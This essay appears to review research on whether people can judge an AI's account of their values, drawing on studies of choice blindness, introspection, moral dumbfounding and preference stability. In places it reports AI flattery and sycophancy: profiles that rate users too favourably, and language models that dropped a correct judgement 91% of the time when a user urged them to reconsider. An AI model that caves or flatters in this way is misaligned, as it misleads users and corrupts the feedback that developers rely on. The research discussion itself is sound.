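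Each participant considered ten imaginary work situations and read three unlabelled replies to each. One reply used the AI's profile of the participant, one used the participant's own questionnaire answers, and one used no personal information. This gave 600 ratings. Overall, participants preferred the replies based on the AI's profile to both others, although the results varied a good deal between people and situations.

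The comparison with the generic replies rules out the possibility that participants would have liked any competent reply equally well. It doesn't show that the AI's profile was more accurate than participants' own answers, because only the replies based on the AI's profile also drew on excerpts from participants' real conversations. As in the VAPT study, participants might have recognised their own phrases.

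Shang and colleagues also found that the AI rated people too highly on socially desirable traits. When participants reviewed their profiles alongside the evidence, some corrected the AI and some changed their ratings of themselves. If people tend to shift their self-ratings towards an overly favourable profile, reviewing it could make those ratings less accurate while bringing them closer to the AI's.

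People can also object to an account because they don't want the AI to have it. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that an AI had drawn from their chat histories. On average, the users were more curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Sometimes they thought the inference was wrong or distorted. Other times they accepted it as correct but wanted it hidden, or didn't think the system needed it. A developer therefore shouldn't treat every deleted inference as a mistake, or every inference that users leave alone as confirmed.

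### Asking people before they see the AI's account

The simplest way to keep an AI from influencing people's judgement is to ask for their judgement before showing them the AI's. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, did this with 18 people who shared 79 chat logs from messaging services such as WhatsApp and Discord. An AI rated how strongly each person expressed ten of Schwartz's values in each relationship. Before seeing any results, participants said whether they agreed with statements comparing two relationships, for example that they showed more achievement towards their adviser than towards their friends. The system put the two relationships in random order, so a habit of agreeing couldn't by itself make participants' answers match the AI's ratings.

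Excluding neutral answers, participants agreed with the AI about the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Because they answered first, the AI can't have influenced their answers. Knowing the average profile wouldn't help the AI either, since each question compares two of the same person's relationships.

An AI could still do well by relying on stereotypes about relationships. Most people probably show more ambition to an adviser than to their friends, and both the participants and the AI could know this without noticing anything particular about the person. The researchers could check for this by telling strangers only who the two contacts were and asking them the same questions, much as Carlson did with his control group.

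The 71.2% also comes from the easiest cases, because for each participant the researchers asked only about the largest statistically significant differences the AI had found, up to ten. Koo and colleagues don't claim that what people express in a relationship is what they value overall. One participant said he valued achievement far more than his online chats suggested.

Later in the session, participants could read the conversations behind the AI's ratings. One man noticed that some of his results were the complete opposite of his earlier answers. After reading the AI's notes and his old messages, he said he couldn't dispute its logic and hadn't been thinking of all those conversations. He had better evidence than the doctoral student in the VAPT study, because he could reread what he had written. But he read it alongside the AI's interpretations, which were sometimes wrong for other participants.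 Another participant rejected a rating because the AI had based it on a joke with his mother that it took at face value.

Koo and colleagues left out the smallest differences because they didn't think participants could judge them. If an AI finds a subtle difference that a person doesn't perceive, the difference may be real or it may be noise, and the person's opinion can't settle which. This is a problem for using AI to tell people things they don't know about themselves, because those are the claims they are least able to check.

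## Experiments on whether people know what they chose and why

Asking a user whether an AI has described her values correctly assumes that she can check the description against what she knows about herself. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with the job offer that she once turned down a promotion because independence matters more to her than status. To check this, she has to remember the decision and know how much independence and status influenced it. If the chatbot adds that she values independence because her parents were strict, she also has to know how she came to value it. Psychologists have tested whether people know such things about themselves, and their results vary widely.

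### The stocking experiment

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one experiment, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when the interviewer asked about it directly.

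Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by naming a plausible cause rather than by recalling how they made it, so they are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. In another of their experiments, students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, so both groups may have been relying on a shared theory about what moves readers.

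In a third experiment, students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other. His looks, accent and mannerisms hardly differed, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. A user who likes a chatbot's manner might likewise rate its account of her values as more accurate and sincerely deny that its manner influenced her.

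The evidence doesn't justify a general distrust of self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. We also can't tell from the experiment which shoppers were mistaken. About a quarter of them would have chosen the right-hand pair even if position had no effect, and those shoppers were correct to say that position hadn't influenced them.

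*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking experiment, argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to report. A shopper may know that the last pair of stockings seemed softest to her without knowing that its position made it seem so. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know more about their own emotions, evaluations and plans than observers do. This concession matters because a value is more like an evaluation than a hidden cause.

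### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to catch people giving reasons for a choice they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. On three trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. Failure to notice such a swap is called choice blindness.

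Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once. Johansson and colleagues counted a swap as noticed if the participant gave any sign that something seemed wrong, even if they couldn't say what. Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly specific questions, then revealed the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped photographs. Including these later claims, even those from people who also picked out photographs that hadn't been swapped, brought the total to no more than 26%. Participants were no better at noticing swaps between dissimilar faces than between similar ones.

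Some explanations could only have been about the face the participant had not chosen. Others fit the original choice instead. For example, someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as confident and detailed as those of real ones. Before revealing the trick, the researchers described such an experiment to participants who had reported nothing odd. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% believed they would have noticed the swaps in such an experiment.

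Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if asked to look for them. Their experiment measured what people notice when they have no reason to be suspicious. A user who reads a chatbot's account of her values is probably just as unsuspecting, unless someone asks her to look for mistakes.

Few people care which of two strangers' faces they preferred, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tried the method on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some participants rated general principles, and others rated current controversies such as government surveillance of e-mail. When participants folded the first page of the survey behind the clipboard, a slip of paper carrying some of the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard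 and came off the page, uncovering reversed versions. Someone who had agreed with forbidding surveillance now appeared to have agreed with permitting it.

The experimenter asked participants to read two of the reversed statements aloud, checked the apparent answer with them and asked them to explain it. Participants noticed 41% of the reversals at once, usually saying that they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. The total rose to 47% when it included cases where participants said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Of the 160 participants, 69% missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. Three raters judged the arguments from transcripts without knowing the original answers.

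People were more likely to notice a reversal if their original answer was far from the middle of the scale, but they still missed 31% of reversals when they had answered 1 or 9. Those who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice than others. A user's confidence that she knows her own values is therefore a poor reason to expect her to catch an AI's mistakes about them.

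### Noticing a swap without reporting it

Some people who say nothing may have noticed the swap. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) found that participants' pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported anything, and concluded that people detect swaps but hesitate to report them. The wider pupils suggest that participants retained some trace of their original choice, but don't establish that they consciously knew what had happened.

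Whether people speak up also depends on whom they are dealing with. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, reported in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, in which they gave participants hints about the experimenter's competence. Participants were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed less reliable. If the same is true of chatbots, a user who trusts one may assume that a mismatch is her own mistake.

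Either way, the developer receives the same mistaken "yes". But a user who senses that something is wrong with the AI's account needs encouragement to disagree, while one who notices nothing needs to see the account next to her earlier answers.

### Swapped choices between AI replies

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested choice blindness on a task that developers use to collect training data. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies and picked the better one in each pair. After each of ten of these choices, they had to justify their decision on a new page that showed only one reply, under a heading that identified it as the one they had picked. On four of these ten pages, the reply shown was the one they had rejected.

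Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the written justification explicitly said that the displayed reply was not the one the participant had chosen. Criticising the reply didn't count. Language models did the coding, and they also sorted the justifications by which reply they matched. Here is the result after several rounds of review:

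| Category | Number of 200 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the swap | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Recalled: matches the reply the participant chose | 69 | Praises details about Columbus's plans that only the chosen reply contained |
| Accepted: matches the swapped reply | 42 | Praises a clear list of steps that only the swapped reply contained |
| Generic: could match either reply | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

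The accepted justifications are the clearest cases of choice blindness. In one, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a reply that explained a link with the planet Venus, but the next page showed one saying that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised the second reply as "specific and accurate".

Only 42 of the 182 unnoticed swaps, or 23%, produced justifications like this. In 38%, participants gave reasons that suited the reply they had originally chosen. Wu interprets these as implicit memory, but some participants may have written down what they remembered without reading the page closely. The generic justifications, such as "Good response", are uninformative because they fit any reply. The 9% detection rate may understate what participants noticed. According to Wu, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had not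 objected to any swap during the task described the manipulation afterwards.

This was one small study of unfamiliar texts, and participants had little at stake. They agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so many of their preferences were probably weak. They also couldn't see the two replies side by side when they justified their choice. People have stronger views about their own values and more reason to care about a mistake, but personal relevance may not help much. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, it made no difference to how often young people noticed swaps. In the moral survey, adults missed about half of the reversals.

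Wu presents the 91% of swaps that went unnoticed as a problem for training AI on human preferences. But annotation platforms don't normally swap people's choices, so this figure doesn't measure how many training labels are wrong. In a separate experiment in the same paper, Wu deliberately reversed 10% of the labels used to train a small reward model, and its accuracy on the standard test fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A developer who trained on users' mistaken verdicts might see just as little evidence that the labels were wrong.

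Using AI judges instead of people wouldn't solve the problem. Wu told 15 language models, all older than today's best, that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine of them almost always objected. But when a user correctly stated a model's choice and urged it to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

### How false feedback changes later attitudes

People who accept a false record of their opinions may then change those opinions. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Participants said how they intended to vote and rated 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The experimenter then secretly covered 113 participants' answers with a set that favoured the other side.

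Each participant discussed about four altered answers, and 22% of the altered answers were corrected. The experimenter then added up the answers to see which coalition they favoured, and 92% of participants accepted a total that contradicted their original position. When participants marked their voting intention again on a 100-millimetre line, their marks had moved an average of 16 millimetres towards the coalition favoured by the false total. In a control group with unaltered answers, the marks moved by less than 2 millimetres.

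Hall and colleagues describe 48% of the participants with altered answers as open to changing sides, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. About 29% switched coalitions or went from supporting one to being undecided. Of the participants who resisted the false total, around half cited their ideological identity or how they had voted before.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these shifts last. In the study, 140 participants at Lund University rated 12 political statements on a tablet. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, but with two moved to the opposite side of the scale. One group only had to read out and confirm the answers, while the other also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers.

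The researchers asked participants for new ratings later in the same session and again about a week later, before telling them about the manipulation. Attitudes had shifted in both groups, and the shift was still there after a week. It was considerably larger among participants who had explained their supposed answers. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results.

False feedback doesn't always have lasting effects. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that people came to prefer faces they had been misled into thinking they had chosen, but Strandberg and colleagues note that this effect was gone a week later. A large study in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions. Participants were less confident in the altered answers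 even when they didn't notice the swap, which fits the evidence from people's pupils.

In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback on survey answers led people to see themselves, at least for the moment, as more open to competing candidates. An AI's account of someone's values might have a similar effect.

### Can asking "is this you?" change the answer?

If a chatbot tells the woman that she values security more than independence and asks why she thinks this fits, she will probably find reasons. Finding them may make her believe the account more firmly a week later, and a questionnaire she fills in after that is no longer an independent check on it. The VAPT participant who began to doubt his own answer after reading the AI's reasoning may have been persuaded in this way.

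Participants in choice blindness experiments, however, thought they were looking at their own answers, while a user knows that an account of her values comes from an AI and has less reason to defend it. A chatbot with memory can blur this difference, for example by wrongly telling her that she said in March that security comes first. Unless she checks the transcript, she is then in much the same position as the people with the altered surveys.

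A developer can reduce the risk by recording the user's priorities before she sees the AI's account, and by asking her what is wrong with the account instead of why it fits. Researchers could measure how much the question matters by randomly assigning users to explain why an account fits them, explain why it doesn't, or see no account. If the groups' values differed a week later, the questioning would have changed the values it was supposed to measure.

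### Evidence that people know how they decide

People can be quite accurate about their priorities when nobody suggests a false answer. In the first study of *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices, each between two hypothetical rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute.

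The researchers then estimated the weights from the choices themselves. One of their models assumes that people add up a home's attributes:

value of a home = (weight of size × its size) + (weight of kitchen × its kitchen quality) + …

Suppose someone choosing a home gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality a weight of 0.20 and everything else 0. On scales from 0 to 1, home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. The weighted total is 0.715 for A and 0.555 for B, so this person should choose A. A computer can estimate the weights that best explain 100 such choices. Morris and colleagues also modelled shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone, because only 40% of participants across the studies used the full weighted total.

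On average, a participant's reported weights correlated .80 with the estimated ones. The average correlation was .86 in a second study of homes and .57 in a study of films, where participants had to watch a trailer for one of the films they chose. About half of the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlation in the first study was still .75 without them. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of only .44.

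Part of this accuracy could come from knowing what most people want in a home, just as an AI can score well by knowing the average profile. To test this, the researchers showed each new participant all of one earlier participant's choices and paid them for guessing that person's weights accurately. These observers' guesses correlated with the estimated weights at about .63 for homes and .32 for films, well below the .80 and .57 for the people who had made the choices. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed this standard in 1977, arguing that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

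Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the choices were artificial and the stakes low. The table listed every attribute, so participants didn't have to work out what might matter to them. The researchers had also told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. People may know less, or admit less, about choices that involve other people. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance across participants, and their answers to questionnaires about self-insight didn't predict it. So even if most users know their priorities well, a developer can't identify those users by asking how well they know themselves.

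These findings are compatible with choice blindness, because Morris and colleagues asked people to describe their own priorities, while the choice blindness experiments tested whether people would reject a false description. The woman may be able to say accurately how she weighs independence against security, but still accept a chatbot's mistaken account if she reads it before forming her own.

### Which kind of self-knowledge a verdict needs

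To judge whether an AI has understood their values, people mainly need to know how much weight they give to different things, because an order of priorities is much like a set of weights. The evidence that people know themselves is strongest for this kind of self-knowledge, but it concerns homes and films, not values that apply across a whole life.

The woman needs to know what she chose only when the AI cites her past decisions as evidence. People can accept a false record of their choices within moments of making them, so her messages are better evidence of what she chose than her agreement with the AI's account.

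She can correctly confirm that independence matters more to her than status without knowing whether this comes from her upbringing or temperament. But if the chatbot says she values independence because her parents were strict, her agreement may mean only that the explanation sounds plausible.

Causes also matter when a choice didn't come from a value at all. Suppose she preferred the last of four job offers partly because she read it last, as the shoppers did with the stockings, and then told the chatbot she preferred it because it offered the most independence. A chatbot that learned from her choice and her explanation would treat them as two pieces of evidence that she values independence, even though both came from the order of the offers.

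## Whether people can state their values in full

Morris and colleagues gave their participants a list of attributes to weigh, but a user who tells a chatbot what matters to her has to come up with the list herself. She may leave out a value she has never put into words, or name one with a word like "independence" that means different things to different people. Her priorities may also depend on the situation, and she may have no preference on some questions until somebody asks.

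### Principles people follow but can't state

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, compared the moral principles people follow with the ones they can state. On a website, 332 people rated what the main character did in 32 short scenarios, from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). Most scenarios belonged to pairs that differed in one respect. In one scenario, Frank pushes a man off a footbridge into the path of a moving boxcar, which slows it and saves five people further along the track. In the paired scenario, Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off the bridge, with the same outcome but without touching him.

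In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings differed reliably in the direction the researchers had predicted. People judged harm more harshly if someone caused it by acting instead of by failing to act, if it was the means to a goal instead of a side effect, or if it involved physical contact. The researchers then showed participants pairs that they had rated in line with one of these principles and asked them to justify the difference. Both texts were on the screen. These are the main results from 526 justifications, some of which fell into more than one category:

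| Justification | Acting versus failing to act | Contact versus no contact | Means versus side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a difference that accounts for the ratings | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Expresses uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denies that there is a moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Blames a slip or assumes facts not in the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

Fewer than a third of the justifications accounted for the distinction between means and side effects, even when people could see both stories. If a chatbot had asked these people to list their moral principles, most would probably have left this one out. People could often identify the principle about physical contact, but some then rejected it. One participant felt "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive".

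Some participants may have had no principle to state because they just happened to rate one scenario a 4 and its partner a 3. The rating gaps for means and side effects were mostly small. But the differences between the three principles remained when Cushman and colleagues allowed for the size of the gaps. Their method is weaker evidence that people knowingly used the principles they could state, since participants may have worked them out by comparing the two texts.

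### Moral dumbfounding

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the bolder claim that people often stick to a moral judgement when they have no reasons for it, which he and his colleagues called moral dumbfounding. Their best-known story is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20% of Haidt's participants said at first that this was OK. That rose to 32% after an interviewer argued with those who disapproved, mainly by pointing out that no harm was done. Many people said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong".

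Royzman and colleagues reply that participants did have reasons, which the interviewer overruled. Some had said that the siblings' relationship would suffer. In the story it does not, but participants may not have believed that, and anyone who kept raising the point would have seemed slow or uncooperative. Others may think incest is wrong whether or not it does harm, in which case the interviewer's argument would not have addressed their reason. In the researchers' own studies, participants tended not to believe that the siblings' actions were harmless. They could still be led into statements that made them appear dumbfounded, but they later took these back. After accounting for participants' beliefs about harm and their moral standards, the researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

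That estimate may be too low. It left out everyone who endorsed a reason based on harm or on a moral norm, and *Reasons or rationalizations* argues that endorsing a reason doesn't show that the judgement rests on it. Nisbett and Wilson's participants also gave plausible reasons that had nothing to do with their choices.

Whatever the true rate, an AI can't conclude that a user has no reasons just because she has run out of replies. Suppose the woman with the job offer says she can't move abroad because of her father, and the chatbot answers that he has good doctors. If she falls silent but still won't go, she may doubt the reassurance, or she may think a daughter should be near her father however good his care is.

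### The same words for different standards

People who state a value in the same words may apply it differently. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. Nine practitioners tried it on a task in which GPT-3.5 had to pick out well-known names from tweets. All nine wanted a rule against hashtags, but one meant that the model shouldn't list Nike at all if a tweet contained "#Nike", while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol, so the results matched the second person's grades but not the first's.

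Words for values leave even more room for such differences. The woman in Klingefjord and colleagues' study approved a card about religious adherence but wanted it to apply only to Christians. One user might use "independence" to mean choosing her own working hours, and another might use it to mean never borrowing from her parents. Both would agree with a chatbot that said they valued independence, but it could still give one of them bad advice. Asking them about particular cases would expose the difference.

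### Priorities that depend on the situation

Many people would put both freedom and the sanctity of life on a list of their values. But Maio (2002) points out in *Values* that one person may oppose abortion for the sake of life while another supports it for the sake of freedom. A list doesn't settle such conflicts, and even a ranking may not, because the choice depends on how much of each value is at stake. Someone who ranks independence above security might still accept a slightly stricter boss to get a permanent contract. Priorities can also vary depending on whom a person is with. Koo and colleagues' participants often agreed with the AI that they expressed different values in different relationships.

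Close conflicts also make people's answers less stable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Their larger study analysed 52 people, who made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices, three easy and three hard, came up twice per session, with the patients and their details rearranged. In one of the hard choices, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B only 20, but B had waited longer and could work more hours. The patients also differed in weight and in how many elderly people depended on them.

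The researchers measured stability as how often a person picked the patient they favoured overall, so the lowest possible score was 50%. Average stability was at least 99% for each easy choice and between 86% and 88% for each hard one. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any of the six. If someone picks patient A at random on 86% of occasions, her retest agreement, or how often she gives the same answer when asked again, is only about 76% (0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76).

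Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail. People changed their answers to the hard choices more often when those weights made the two patients nearly equal. A person with fixed priorities could also change her answer if she was almost indifferent between the patients.

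Boerstler and colleagues also built a statistical model of each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of different people. This small gap exaggerates how inconsistent people are. Even when the researchers generated choices from a fixed rule, models of different sessions agreed only 89% of the time. The models of different people also drew on all their sessions, which made them less noisy than models of single sessions.

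A person's ratings can vary even if her priorities don't. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice from 0 to 10, typically about three weeks apart. Agreement between the two ratings was moderate, at .59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that her opinion had changed. The weights people gave to criteria such as originality and clarity didn't change significantly. However, the analysis estimated average weights for the group, so changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

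Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI to the first round of ratings and had it select ideas for the second. The selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but an idea repeated unchanged in both rounds rose by 0.44, so the tuning had no detectable benefit. A chatbot may likewise seem to know its user better after a month partly because she is rating it more generously. A developer could check by asking her to rate an old account of her values again alongside the new one.

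### Preferences formed when someone asks

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked a question. Simon and colleagues (2008) cite a description of such preferences as "invented rather than found". Someone who has never considered a question has to build an answer from whatever comes to mind, which can depend on how the question is worded.

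Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that which option people appear to prefer can depend on the form of answer they are asked for. Participants chose between two bets, one with a better chance of winning and one with a bigger prize, such as a 90% chance of $4 and a 10% chance of $40 (these figures are invented). Later they put a price on each bet separately. People who had chosen the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards. An AI that tried to learn which bet such a person prefers would get one answer from her choices and another from her prices.

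Many people are more familiar with values like equality than with gambles, but they may seldom have thought about why they hold those values. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, tested the idea that values are widely shared beliefs that people rarely question. In their first experiment, having people analyse their reasons for particular values led them to change those values. In the second, this happened only when the researchers hadn't given people arguments supporting the values. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, found that people who first came up with support for equality were less persuaded by a message attacking it.

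A chatbot that asks the woman why independence matters to her may therefore change how much it matters. Unlike choice blindness, this requires no false feedback. She might still have held the value before the chatbot asked, and lived by it for years without needing to defend it.

### Criteria that change during grading

People also revise their standards while they are judging an AI. In Shankar and colleagues' study, five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said it was "hard to know until you see it".

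Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They doubt more time would stop it, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. But each participant used the tool for at most 40 minutes, so the study can't show whether criteria eventually settle.

Later work has found similar changes among other kinds of experts. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), specialists made their criteria for a chatbot more descriptive as they reviewed them, and disagreed with some of an AI judge's scores. Some developers now design tools around criteria drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticises tools that require criteria upfront and instead derives criteria from examples, while *RubricCraft* (2026) looks for them in the differences between an AI's attempts at the same task.

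Drift can be an improvement, as when a grader notices a fault she hadn't thought of. But the two practitioners who relaxed their rule about proper nouns did so after seeing the model's output. A user who reads many AI descriptions of herself might similarly start judging them against one another and stop noticing what they all leave out.

### What an AI could be right about

Whether the AI is right depends on what values are. One view is that people have stable values, which they or an AI can discover. On this view, the chatbot is right if its account matches the priorities the woman had before the conversation. She may be wrong to reject that account, just as many of Cushman and colleagues' participants couldn't explain a distinction that their own ratings followed. The near-perfect stability of the easy kidney choices also supports this view.

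If people partly form their values when asked about them, some of the chatbot's claims describe values that don't yet exist. Suppose the woman has never weighed security against independence, and her answer would depend on how the question was worded. Then "Security comes first" was neither true nor false of her. If she accepts it and starts turning down risky jobs, it may become true, but the chatbot will have influenced her values rather than discovered them. It would have been accurate to say that she hadn't decided. A developer could look for such cases by asking the same question in several ways and treating conflicting answers as a sign that the person may have no settled priority.

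A third view is that a person's values are what she would endorse on reflection. The principle about physical contact shows how this differs from the first view. An AI that studied people's ratings would conclude that contact matters to them morally, and this would help it predict their ratings. But some people rejected the principle once they noticed it. On the reflective view, the AI would be wrong about what these people value, even though it was right about how they judge.

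Reflection can resolve conflicts between the values people express. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* describes two forums on energy policy in West Germany, where the values participants expressed informally conflicted substantially with those from a formal procedure, but the participants were able to resolve the conflicts. It is hard, though, to decide which kind of reflection counts. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports three experiments in which people who thought about reasons were more sensitive to moral norms than people who relied on intuition. Neither group's answers are obviously truer, and testing whether an endorsement is considered is a separate problem. Thinking may not be enough either. *Rethinking value elicitation for personal consequential decisions* (1999) supports the organisation theorist James March's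 view that people discover their values best by choosing and experimenting. The woman, for example, may not find out how much her independence matters to her until she has lived abroad.

Different views may fit different values of the same person. The woman may always have cared more about her family than about power, and an AI can discover that. But she may never have decided between security and independence, in which case an AI that ranks them goes beyond the evidence, even if she agrees with the ranking. Close cases are often what an AI most needs to know about. Boerstler and colleagues note that hard choices reveal the most about how a person decides, while nearly everyone gave the same answers to the easy ones.

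### Recognising a value one can't state

People who can't state a value may still recognise it when they see it. In Shankar and colleagues' study, eight of the nine practitioners were pleasantly surprised that the criteria EvalGen suggested reflected what they wanted, and one said the suggestions helped with writer's block.

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) tested this more directly in *DimSteer*, though for writing style rather than values. Sixteen people revised drafts written by a language model. Each first wrote down what they meant to change. The system then offered up to three sliders for qualities that varied among the model's drafts, such as formality or vividness. All 16 agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, but 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes.

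One participant wrote that a message needed "more seriousness", then recognised the formality slider as what they had meant. They had already written down the wish, so the slider can't have created it. Another wanted a description of a storm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, and liked a slider labelled "Dissonance", saying "I couldn't think of how to describe it". This person may have recognised an existing wish or formed a more specific one on the spot. Mallavarapu and Gu didn't include decoy sliders, so we can't tell whether people would have liked irrelevant ones just as much.

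*DiscoverLLM* (2026) trained a model to help people who start writing without a clear idea of what they want. Some users said that it "knew my needs". This praise may not show that the model understood them, because they might have said the same of a model that offered attractive options until one appealed to them.

Nobody has tested whether people would recognise the moral principles they fail to state. Cushman and colleagues asked participants for justifications but didn't offer any to choose from. Researchers could show each participant her own ratings with several principles, only one of which fits the ratings, and ask which one she had followed. They would also need to ask whether she approves of that principle, since she might recognise it as her own and wish she didn't follow it.

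## Predicting choices the AI has not seen

People can leave values out when they describe themselves, and they can accept a wrong description. A researcher can avoid both problems by testing whether an AI's account of a person's values predicts her choices, instead of asking her to judge the account. The test uses held-out choices, which are decisions of hers that the AI has not seen and must predict. If the chatbot is right that the woman with the job offer puts independence above security, its account should help someone guess which of two other jobs she would prefer.

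*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) used later decisions in this way. A language model asked people about subjects such as when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The participants then judged new cases, and the researchers compared questioning methods by how well the model predicted those judgements.

### How the test works

The AI first writes its account of the woman's values, and the researchers lock the text so that nobody can adjust it to fit her later answers. She doesn't read it, because reading such an account can change how people describe themselves.

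She then faces a series of new dilemmas. Each should make her give up one thing she cares about for another, such as a permanent contract for the freedom to set her own hours. A choice between a good job and a bad one would reveal little, since almost everyone would choose the good one.

A model predicts each of her choices from the account alone. If it could also read her messages, it might succeed by using details that the account leaves out or gets wrong.

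A couple of weeks later, she answers the same dilemmas again. Her retest agreement is the share of answers she repeats. The researchers also need a baseline prediction that uses no information about her. For each dilemma, they can guess the option that most people in a comparison group chose. This average-person guess is the counterpart of the average profile in distinctive accuracy.

### An example with 100 dilemmas

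Suppose the woman answers 100 dilemmas with two options each. The AI predicts 74 of her answers correctly, and guessing what the average person would choose gets 68 right. When she answers the same dilemmas again, she makes the same choice in 85 of them.

Some researchers divide an AI's accuracy by the person's retest agreement, on the grounds that nobody can predict her more reliably than she repeats herself. The result is called normalised accuracy. Another measure is how far the AI gets from the average-person guess towards her retest agreement:

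normalised accuracy of the AI = 74 / 85 = .87

normalised accuracy of the average-person guess = 68 / 85 = .80

share of the gap closed by the AI = (74 − 68) / (85 − 68) = 6 / 17 = 35%

The AI predicts the woman's answers 87% as well as she repeats them herself, and a developer could truthfully advertise that figure. But a guess that uses no information about her scores 80% on the same measure, so the AI has closed only about a third of the gap between that guess and her own consistency.

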